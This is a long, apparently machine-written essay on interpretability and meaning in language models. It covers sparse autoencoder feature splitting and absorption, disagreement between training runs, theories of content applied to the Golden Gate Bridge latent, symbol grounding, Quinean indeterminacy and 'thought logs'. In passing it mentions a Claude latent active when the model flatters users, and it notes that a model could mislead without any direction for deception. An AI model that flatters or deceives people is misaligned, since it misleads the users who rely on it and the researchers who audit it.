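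| Size of dictionary | Active on words in "ah-" | "ab-" | "ap-" | "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048, separate latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" had taken over most of these words. Peng and colleagues explain the dip with the example of pets. If a dictionary has room for only one latent, the best one is a general direction for pets, with a little of dog and cat mixed in. With room for two, the best pair is pet-plus-dog and pet-plus-cat, so no latent is active for all pets. With room for three, pet, dog and cat can each have their own latent. They call the mixtures molecules. However, the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents per text as the largest, so the limit on active latents also matters and may be the main cause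 of splitting.

These results support the theory, but Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested it on a language model's activation vectors, the source of most of the evidence that dictionaries are unstable. They name that test as a natural next step.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Feature splitting is not necessarily a problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a small "l". Together they cover the words that start with the letter, and either level of detail could be useful.

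Absorption is harder to notice. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on a small model that was itself trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", because "Lily" now had its own latent, so the general latent meant something like "female words except Lily".

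This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model's direction for female is (1, 0) and its direction for Lily is (0, 1). "Mary" then gives the vector (1, 0), and "Lily", which has both features, gives (1, 1).

| Directions of the two latents | Active for "Mary" | Active for "Lily" | Penalty for "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | First at 1 | Both at 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | First at 1 | Second at 1.41 | 1.41 |

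Both dictionaries reconstruct both vectors exactly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its first latent points exactly in the direction for female, yet does not activate on "Lily".

In this example, the dot product of the model's vector with (1, 0) is 1 for both names, so the model has a constant direction for female that the dictionary fails to track. Chanin and colleagues found evidence of the same thing in a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained a probe to detect words starting with "S" and found a latent that seemed to do the same job. But the latent did not activate on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction had a small component along the probe's. Because this latent was about five times as active as the general one usually was, it contributed about as much of the "starts with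 S" direction. Removing it greatly affected the model's tendency to name "S" as the first letter, but removing only the part that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the same direction for "short" as for other words starting with "S". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

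Sparsity can also lead a dictionary to combine features that the model represents separately. In Leask and colleagues' example, a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe any coloured shape with two of them, such as blue and square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one latent to describe a coloured shape. The larger dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty, but it has no latent for blue alone.

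Bussmann and colleagues reduce these problems by training nested dictionaries, which they name after Matryoshka dolls. The first few latents have to rebuild the vector on their own, a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. A general latent in the first group still has to activate on "Lily", because the first group can't use a specialised latent added in a larger group. This greatly reduced absorption and made the rebuilt vectors only slightly less accurate. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that different training runs find the same features.

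### How much dictionaries differ

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members have no smaller parts. They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 Small. If adding a latent from the larger dictionary helped the smaller one rebuild vectors more accurately, that latent carried information the smaller one lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

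One way to test whether latents are atomic is to train a second sparse autoencoder on their directions. One such autoencoder, trained on the directions of 49,152 latents, had 2,304 latents of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

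This evidence against atoms is weaker than it looks, because the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions. The direction for Einstein could also lie close to the one for scientists because their meanings are related, even if the model doesn't build one from the other.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They counted a latent as shared if comparing the encoders and comparing the decoders both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small research model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the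 latents in an autoencoder appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to word fragments, often in other languages. A single dictionary is therefore likely to miss some interpretable features. Agreement also depended on how the dictionaries were trained. Those trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths agreed more than those that kept only the k largest. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found over 90 percent agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the space rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

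### What the recovery principle explains

The recovery principle predicts that small dictionaries will be incomplete, as Leask and colleagues found. It can also account for part of the disagreement between training runs. Peng and colleagues repeated this comparison on the Gemini embeddings:

| Latents in each dictionary | Share matched between two runs | Number matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
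| 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,856 |

As the dictionaries grow, the share of latents that the runs have in common falls, but their number rises. We would expect this if every run finds a growing core of shared features and fills the rest of its dictionary differently. Peng and colleagues' finding that latents with a match in every larger dictionary tend to be active more often supports this. Paulo and Belrose's results are less clear. In their dictionaries, the most frequently active latents occurred in all nine runs and the least active in only one, but many unshared latents were active more often than the average shared one.

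The principle doesn't explain what the unmatched latents are, and they make up almost half of a dictionary of 32,768 latents. They could be rare features, mixtures or accidents of training, and the theory provides no way to tell which.

The theory's account of absorption assumes that the narrow feature is sometimes stronger than the broad one. Under this and other conditions, Peng and colleagues prove that large dictionaries recover both features. Suppose Lily has strength 2 and female has strength 1. To rebuild the resulting vector, (1, 2), the absorbing dictionary in the table would need its second latent at 2.83 and its first at −1, but negative strengths aren't allowed. If Lily is never stronger than female, absorption still works. The theory can therefore explain the absorption in Chanin and colleagues' dictionaries only if those dictionaries were too small or too sparse, and it predicts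 a remedy only if strengths in language models vary enough.

Peng and colleagues say that very large dictionaries can still contain molecules if too few latents can be active at once. Their example is a dictionary that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco have similar directions. They think these latents share a feature for the region and would separate if the sparsity penalty were lower. This prediction is testable, but nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real model, so a defender of the theory can often blame a failed test on the wrong setting. Allowing more active latents may also have a drawback, since Paulo and Belrose found that it made different runs agree less.

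### Circles and regions

Some of what a model represents may not correspond to single directions. Leask and colleagues cite a study in which a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructed the days of the week as points around a circle. There is no natural way to divide a position on a circle into separate features.

Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. So can the same four latents turned by 45 degrees. For the point (0.87, 0.5), the first set uses strengths of 0.87 and 0.5, and the second uses 0.97 and 0.26. The two sets have equal average penalties over the whole circle, so different training runs could settle on different sets. Paulo and Belrose suggest that this might cause some of the disagreement they found. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply here, because four directions in a plane violate its condition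 on A.

Peng and colleagues reply that separate features can produce such shapes if their strengths are correlated. For example, suppose each day of the week has its own direction, perpendicular to the other six, and each day also activates its two neighbours' directions at half strength. Monday's vector is then 1 unit from Tuesday's, 1.58 from Wednesday's and 1.73 from Thursday's, and the days form a loop. Peng and colleagues found small groups of latents that trace similar curves for dates and colours. A circle therefore doesn't refute their theory, but it also doesn't show that the model treats the days as seven separate features. That depends on whether later layers use the seven strengths or the position on the circle.

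A concept could also be a region of the space that several directions mark out together. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes that attributes such as "can fly" and "can hunt" have directions, and that a thing has an attribute if its vector lies far enough along that attribute's direction. The concept of a bird of prey is then the region where both conditions hold. Broader concepts have fewer conditions and larger regions, so the region for birds contains the region for birds of prey. Xiong reports that the vectors of language models fit this picture for animals, plants, food, events and kinds of thought, but GPT-4o supplied the lists of attributes, so the test partly compares one language model with another. If Xiong is right, models have elementary features for attributes but not for most concepts. The proposal also shares an old problem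 with definitions, which is that members of a category can lack its typical attributes, as penguins are birds but can't fly.

### How much of a model is made of features?

Evidence that models represent many features as directions supports only a weak version of the linear hypothesis. A complete list of features would require a strong version, in which a model represents everything it uses as a direction and every direction has a meaning people can recognise.

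The strong version assumes that the world divides into simple features at one natural level. But it's unclear whether "dog" is a simple feature, a group of breeds or a combination of traits, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". Making a dictionary larger doesn't answer this question. A large enough dictionary could give each training text its own latent and rebuild the text's vector perfectly from that latent alone, but it would explain nothing. The uniqueness theorem excludes such dictionaries only if they also have to rebuild the vectors of all other possible texts.

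Some directions may also stand for steps in the model's own computation. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value is not a property of the program's input. If a language model had a direction for something similar, that direction could have a single meaning that never changes. But researchers who label latents by looking at the texts that activate them would probably find no pattern in those texts.

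A system does not need an internal item for everything it can be said to know. A chess program may choose a move because it searched thousands of positions and this move led to the best results. Its choice reflects the fact that the move is better than the alternatives, but the program may not store the reasons the move is better. Similarly, a language model could follow a rule of grammar through many small adjustments, without a direction for the rule. It could also mislead people without a direction for deception, so even a complete list of its features might not show that it will never lie.

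These are possibilities, not findings about particular models. They aren't evidence against the features researchers have found, but they mean that finding more features won't by itself show that the list can be completed.

### Parts of a vector and parts of a meaning

Even a stable, complete dictionary of features might not give the meanings of words. Grindrod considers the "feature composition view", in which a word's meaning is built from features. The meaning of "king" might consist of masculine, royal, leader and head of a family. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove ferocious and dangerous from "lion" and add cuddly and soft.

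One argument for this view is that the latents must be parts of the meaning because adding them together rebuilds the vector. Grindrod rejects this with an analogy. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Some columns will be identical, so we can use the same column to rebuild several words. Those words share a column because of the font and the way we cut the paper, not because of what they mean. We therefore need further evidence to show that the parts of a vector are parts of a meaning.

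The best such evidence is that people can interpret many latents. Grindrod therefore looks at an example with unusually few active latents, the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim around the mouth. Four latents contribute noticeably: one for forms of "grow", one for the ending "-ing", one for words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and one apparently for verbs about parts of the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence quite well, but they don't define growing. The first latent simply stands for "grow", and the others add grammar and context.

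Other latents also don't look like the building blocks of meaning. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B includes latents for salt, air conditioning and a keyword in computer code. Grindrod adds that Anthropic's largest dictionary has 34 million latents, far more than there are words, so its size doesn't limit it to a small set of basic meanings.

Fodor helped to develop a theory of this kind in the 1960s, but he later gave several arguments against it. One is the residuum problem. Everything red is coloured, so "colour" seems to be part of the meaning of "red". The rest of the meaning would then be whatever distinguishes red from other colours, but it's hard to see what that could mean on its own. If it applies only to red things, it already picks out red, and "colour" is redundant. Grindrod doesn't endorse any solution, and he points out that vectors make the problem worse because features come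 in degrees. For example, we can halve the strength of "royal" in the vector for "king", but it is unclear what the result would mean.

The mathematics also leaves something undetermined when one feature implies another, as red implies colour. Suppose colour has the direction (1, 0) and a text about something red gives the vector (1, 1). We could describe this vector as colour at 1 plus a remainder of (0, 1), or as colour at 2 plus a remainder of (−1, 1). Peng and colleagues show that such descriptions are equally good, so the vectors don't determine what is left of red without colour. They do determine when each feature is active, since in both descriptions the remainder is active exactly when the text is about something red.

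A defender of elementary features can therefore say that the second feature means red, not red minus colour. This avoids the residuum problem but gives up the idea that "red" has "colour" as a part. Grindrod similarly thinks sparse autoencoders suggest atomism rather than a theory of definitions, because they produce a flat list of separately labelled items. He prefers to treat the items as further points in the network of similarities, alongside words.

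## What fixes content: causes, function, use, or nothing determinate

Even if researchers had a complete dictionary of a model's latents, and each latent was active in the same circumstances in every text, they would still have to work out what each one represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a latent from Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet that is active mainly on text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, though other bridges can activate it too. When researchers amplified this latent, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge.

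The latent whose obvious label is "Golden Gate Bridge" might represent the bridge itself, talk of the bridge, or the words likely to come next in a text about it. These usually occur together, so most texts don't help us choose between them, but the unusual cases below do. A single latent doesn't make a claim, so the table treats its activity as the claim that the bridge is the thing in question, that someone is talking about the bridge, or that words about the bridge are coming.

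| The latent is active on | The bridge | Talk of the bridge | Words to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of the bridge, followed by a question about cooking | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| The last sentence about the bridge before a change of subject | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| A sentence about San Francisco, just before the bridge comes up | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| An article about the Brooklyn Bridge | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

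A theory of content should tell us which column is right, without assuming that the latent already has a meaning.

### Causes

According to causal theories, a mental symbol represents whatever causes it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* motivates the idea with a photograph of one of two identical twins. It looks equally like both, but it is a photograph of the one who was in front of the camera.

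The difficulty is to specify which ways of causing a symbol determine its content. Suppose a person's symbol COW becomes active when she sees a cow or a horse at night. We want to say that she mistook the horse for a cow. But if the symbol represents whatever causes it, then its content is "cow or horse at night" instead of "cow", and she made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

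One proposal is that the symbol means only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light. That excludes the horse, but a cow's image on the retina also causes the symbol in good light, and so might a question about which animal gives milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises both problems, using dogs as its example, and finds no generally accepted way to pick out the right causes without presupposing meaning.

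Fodor's own answer, from 1987, was asymmetric dependence. Horses at night cause the symbol COW only because cows do, not the other way around. If cows no longer caused the symbol, horses that look like cows wouldn't cause it either. But if the person's night vision improved and horses stopped causing it, cows still would. The content is the cause that the others depend on, so COW means cow, and applying it to a horse is a mistake.

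This works well for the Brooklyn Bridge. Articles about it presumably activate the latent because they resemble articles about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the dependence doesn't run the other way. The words that follow aren't a problem either, because they come too late to cause the latent's activity.

Asymmetric dependence is less helpful in choosing between the bridge and talk of the bridge. When the model reads text, the bridge affects the latent only through what people have written about it. If they had written the same things about a bridge that didn't exist, the latent would be active on the same texts. The bridge's influence therefore depends on the talk's influence and not the other way round, which suggests that the latent represents talk.

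Vision raises the same problem, because cows affect the concept COW only through images on the retina. Fodor replied that cows produce an open-ended variety of images, and that these images are alike in coming from cows. The latent also responds to varied inputs, including pictures, so it doesn't simply represent the words "Golden Gate Bridge". But the content "talk or pictures of the bridge" fits this variety as well as "the bridge" does.

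### Functions

Another approach is to ask what a state is for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Nicholas Shea's theory, which determines a state's function from its history. A frog snaps its tongue at small black things that fly past. Frogs have kept this habit because those things have usually been flies, which feed them; the size and color of the things gave the frogs no benefit. Snapping therefore succeeds when the frog catches food and fails when it catches something inedible that looks the same. If a state in the frog's brain has the function of guiding the tongue to food, it misrepresents a pellet that triggers it.

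Shea calls a process that makes such a habit last "stabilising". Evolution can stabilise a habit, and so can the habit's contribution to an individual animal's survival. Learning from feedback can too, which makes the theory applicable to language models.

If content depends on history, we can't tell from a model's weights alone what its latents represent. In a thought experiment of Davidson's, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. The copy has no history, so on this theory its states have no function and therefore no content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that Shea accepts this odd result, but thinks the copy's states would acquire content once it started to learn from feedback. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce Claude's weights, the resulting model would have the same latents and activations as Claude, but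 at first the latents would represent nothing.

In pretraining, an algorithm compares a language model's prediction with the token that comes next and adjusts the weights, whether or not the text is true. In a later stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the people are often asked to prefer honest and helpful answers, an answer's truth can affect which habits training reinforces.

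Williams imagines that Poland has just moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". He argues that a model with only pretraining has the prediction task, while human feedback can give a model the task of naming the capital.

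A model's training goal doesn't determine what its internal states represent. Pretraining seems to favour the view that the bridge latent represents upcoming words, but a part of a system can serve a goal by tracking something else, as a thermostat helps an oven bake bread by tracking temperature. A model might likewise predict words by first working out facts about the bridge. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true facts and adjust its answer away from them. It could also predict words from word statistics alone.

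Human feedback gives us a better reason to say that the latent represents the bridge. If people prefer the right answer to a question about the bridge's length, a latent that contributes to the answer helps only if its contribution is accurate about the bridge. A false claim about the bridge would score lower, even if people often write it.

### Can text connect a model to the world?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary will find only more Chinese words when they look one up. It seems impossible to learn what any of the words refers to this way. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

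Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model can escape the grounding problem. They separate reference from other things that researchers call grounding, such as links between words and sensations. Suppose a device recorded everything people saw, heard and did over their lifetimes, and a model learned to predict the next moment of the recordings. The model would connect the word "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs, but it would still have access only to recordings, just as a language model has access only to text. They conclude that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

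The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), holds that an internal state refers to something only if it has a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can supply the causal relation because people who interact with the world write it. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because we have heard or read about it from others. Their main argument that models can meet the selection condition is that human feedback favours internal states that help a model give accurate answers. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they add, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in some areas, such as board games, where a model has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves. They acknowledge that models differ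 substantially from animals because they depend completely on people's contact with the world.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that this history gets its connection to the world from the human raters. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, but a model that gives a wrong answer gets a low score only if a person notices the error. The whole problem can't be that someone else gives the reward, since a dog can learn to find truffles for treats from its owner. But the dog can smell the truffles, whereas the model has only text.

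Raters can also be wrong. If they think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney", and the model's states might then have the function of tracking what raters accept instead of what is true. This is the disjunction problem again, and it is hard to solve where raters are usually right, because tracking either one would lead to almost the same feedback.

Others start from the match between the arrangement of a model's vectors and the arrangement of things in the world. Williams describes studies in which the vectors for colour words partly reproduced the similarities between colours, and others in which researchers could read a place's location from the vectors. He agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that such a match is not enough. Distances between points in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but it doesn't represent asteroids. The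 match has to explain the system's success, and later steps in the system's processing have to respond to the arrangement.

A language model's vectors for colour words might match the colours only because they match patterns of word use, which in turn match the colours. Williams proposes testing this by altering the vectors to fit either the facts or the word statistics better, and seeing which change helps the model more. The test requires cases where the facts and the statistics differ, as they may for "Australia", which might occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. In a 2023 experiment, pushing a model's vectors for cities away from their true latitude and longitude made it worse at naming the country each city is in. The researchers didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the vectors fit word statistics, so the result doesn't show which match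 the model relies on. They also scored answers by their truth, although the model had only learned to predict text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object to appeals to structure in general. An electrical circuit can follow the pattern of the word "and", giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, without meaning "and". This is a good objection to structure alone, but it is less effective against Williams, who also requires the structure to contribute to success at a task, although that task must already be about the world.

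Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves argue that the sentences a language model produces mean nothing, because the model lacks the intentions that determine what a speaker has said. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they think what a speaker has said depends on which one the speaker intended. More generally, a string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something about the speaker has to connect it to a particular language. In their view, people take a model's outputs to be meaningful by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence.

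They support this partly by claiming that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning the word has. That is true of the word's embedding, but its activation vectors change with the context, as they do for "bank". A model can therefore carry information about which meaning is relevant, though this leaves open whether carrying that information amounts to having an intention.

The main reply is that speakers need not fix what their words refer to. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about Peano. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model can inherit reference from its training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. If she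 decided to name her aardvark "Peano", the name would refer to the aardvark when she used it that way. Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this requirement. One is that a model's design, which makes it continue existing patterns of use, takes the place of the intention. The other is that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights as one trained on English. They infer that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But someone who thinks reference comes from history can accept the example and say that the two models' words differ in meaning because their training texts do. The example then supports the same conclusion as the swamp case, that identical vehicles can differ in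 content.

### Inferential roles

Inferential role theories derive content from how a state interacts with other states. "And" means what it does because we infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer A from "A and B". These theories don't require contact with the world, and they suit words such as "justice" that have no clear referent. Millière and Buckner cite Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's argument that models learn such roles from text, since people's writing is full of inferences. But the statistical relations in a model may not be inferences, and a state's role within the model may not determine what the state is about. The bridge latent's links to latents for San Francisco, fog and steel would be part of its content, but the same pattern of links could hold between latents that represent talk about those things rather than the things themselves. If every link counts, these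 theories also face the problems of meaning holism.

Chalmers suggests that a state's usual cause best determines its content in perception, but that its role in further thought matters more for abstract ideas such as democracy. This helps explain why the main theories require both information and use.

### Rival labels for the same activations

All these theories assume that a state has a definite content and try to say what fixes it. Quine doubted that assumption. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, a linguist visits a community whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist translates this as "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also refer to attached rabbit parts or to brief stages in a rabbit's life.

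Pointing doesn't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could point to the ears, then to the feet, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A yes suggests that "gavagai" means "rabbit", but only if the linguist has translated the word for "same" correctly. If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", people who are talking about rabbit parts will also say yes. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers say and do, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

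We could give the bridge latent a rival label of the same kind, "attached parts of the Golden Gate Bridge", which fits every text and picture that the usual label fits. Amplifying the latent produces more sentences containing "Golden Gate Bridge", but a defender of the rival label can take those sentences to be about the parts too. If another latent seems to stand for "one", we can relabel it "parts of one thing".

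A general way to produce such rivals is to pair each thing with a stand-in, such as the region of space it occupies, and reinterpret the properties to match. "The bridge is orange" then means that the bridge's region is occupied by something orange, which is true exactly when the bridge is orange. Relabeling every latent this way changes nothing in the model, including which of its representations are true or false. Both sets of labels predict the same results, so neither more activation data nor interventions can help us choose between them.

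Davidson looked for constraints that would exclude bad interpretations. An interpreter has to work out what people believe and what their words mean at the same time. If someone looks at a tunnel and says "That's a bridge", she may have a false belief, or she may use "bridge" for tunnels. Davidson's principle of charity is to choose the interpretation of people's whole language that makes their beliefs mostly true and consistent. This excludes the label "income tax" for the bridge latent, because it would make most of the model's sentences about the bridge false, but it doesn't exclude the label "region", which makes exactly the same sentences true.

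Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, and he compared it to temperature scales. The same temperature is 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct. If he is right, "bridge" and "the bridge's region" are two ways of recording the same facts about the latent.

Defenders of causal theories can answer that the bridge reflects light into cameras and holds up cars, and a region of space does neither. The causes of the training texts therefore include the bridge itself. Quine's followers may object that "cause" needs interpreting too. But on a causal theory, the causal relation fixes the content, whatever we call it. This seems a good reply to the recipe with regions, though it doesn't exclude the bridge's parts, which also reflect light and hold up cars. The remaining indeterminacy is between very closely connected contents.

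That much indeterminacy does little harm to the one-to-one view, because a code that is one-to-one under one set of labels is also one-to-one under the other, as long as different things have different stand-ins. The choice between the labels "the bridge" and "talk of the bridge" matters more, because it affects which activations count as mistakes.

### Logging what a model believes and wants

Even a correct label for every latent wouldn't tell us what a model takes to be true. Chalmers gives the example of a model in which the concepts of killing and humans are both active, which might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know whether the model believes, wants or is supposing a given proposition (a thought that can be true or false). Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the attempt to find them in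 AI systems propositional interpretability.

His long-term aim is a thought log, which would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and forms the goal of making that move. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he defines attitudes broadly enough to include a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees.

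The project resembles one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1974, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, who can use only behaviour, Lewis's can also use facts about what happens inside Karl. Chalmers points out that nobody has such complete knowledge of a person, whereas researchers can know nearly everything about a model's computations.

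Existing methods provide parts of a log. In one experiment, researchers trained separate probes to find names, countries and the links between them in a model's activation vectors, then combined the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for the kinds of proposition the researchers chose beforehand. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions. Some latents may not be concepts either. One latent in Anthropic's dictionary is active when Claude flatters the user, but Chalmers observes that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy.

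The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) objects that there may be no unique log of a system's attitudes. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets might do so equally well, and the log would depend partly on the interpreter's choices. To avoid this, we would have to give up that account of attitudes or find stricter constraints.

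Constraints can help us choose between explanations of the chess program's move. We could say that it wants to lose and believes that the move loses, which predicts the same move as saying that it wants to win and believes that the move wins. But if the move usually does win, charity counts against the first explanation, since it attributes a false belief to the program. The program's internal states may also count against it, for example if the state we have labelled "losing" is active in positions that are nearly won. Chalmers's approach uses both kinds of evidence, so it doesn't depend on behaviour alone. The objection still applies to rival interpretations that agree about truth and causes, as "bridge" and "bridge parts" do. A log could then have several correct versions, but it would not follow that every version is correct.

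### Contents that no human concept matches

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) raise a different possibility, that a system has contents we lack. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a crucial factor, which it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which we could name, but it might also cut across all our categories, so that none of our words or descriptions would pick it out.

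In that example we at least know the system is sorting things into a category. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that makes maps and keeps redesigning its methods, until its maps mix space, time and politics in ways nobody can read. A familiar output wouldn't guarantee a familiar meaning either, since a system could use English words to express contents of its own.

Followers of Quine and Davidson might say that we can always translate, even if badly. Cappelen and Dever disagree, arguing that we might recognise that a system is classifying things and still have no matching category. Davidson's method also works by attributing beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have.

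They suggest two ways to communicate with such a system. We could find a content of ours that plays a corresponding role. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but someone who treated one as the other would understand most of what mattered. We could also acquire the new content ourselves, perhaps by adding a word to our language and using the way the system sorts things as the standard for applying it.

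Alien content is easy to confuse with indeterminacy, because in both cases we can't write down the one right label. If it is indeterminate which of several contents a latent has, several labels fit everything the latent does, and no new case will separate them. If its content is definite but alien, every label we have fails somewhere. "Disease" fits the patients but not the area of high pressure, and "weather" has the opposite problem. New cases would keep revealing errors in our labels, and we might learn to predict the latent from examples without being able to define it. A code could therefore be one-to-one even if we could never state its meanings in English.

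Researchers may already have found latents with alien content without recognizing them. According to Chalmers, slightly under half of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary seemed interpretable when Claude interpreted them. Some of the others may be artifacts of the autoencoder's training. To show that a latent had alien content, researchers would need evidence that it responds to new cases in an orderly way and that disturbing it makes the model worse at its task.

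## Which tests could tell the views apart

The views in the earlier sections differ on what meaning is, but they often predict the same findings inside a model. The table gives their predictions for four cases.

| Case | Fixed symbols | Patterns that vary with context | Position among other meanings | Elementary features | Can the case decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous word ("bank") | Two symbols | Two families of patterns | Two sets of neighbours | Two sets of active features | No: all predict different vectors |
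| Two names for one thing (the morning star and the evening star) | One symbol or two | Similar patterns | Different positions, perhaps close | Some or all features in common | No: all allow two vehicles |
| The same direction in a new text | Same content | Content may shift | Same content if its relations to other directions stay the same | Same content | Partly: symbols and features predict the same |
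| Two separately trained models | No prediction about matching symbols | No prediction | No prediction, but matching distances would mean matching meanings | Same features, on the strong version | Only against the strong feature view |

A classifier that separates the river sense of "bank" from the financial sense supports all four views equally. An experiment on "bank" can distinguish the views only if it compares occurrences with the same meaning, which makes it an experiment of the third kind. Finding two directions for Venus wouldn't count against any of the four views, since even Fodor allows two symbols for one planet.

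The third case is the most useful because it can distinguish symbols and features from Smolensky's patterns. To distinguish symbols from features, researchers would also have to test whether the vehicles combine like the parts of a sentence. All of these experiments require a way to tell what a direction represents.

### Three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept into tests for language models. On this account, a set of activation vectors represents a property if it meets three criteria:

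- Information: the vectors carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a vector can be wrong about the property.

Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, and each criterion suggests a way to check this.

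### What a probe can show

Probes test whether a model's vectors contain a given kind of information. Researchers run the model on many sentences and save the vector it computes for one labeled word in each. They train the probe on most of these examples to predict the label, such as noun or verb, from the vector, then test it on the rest. Training changes only the probe, which never receives the sentences.

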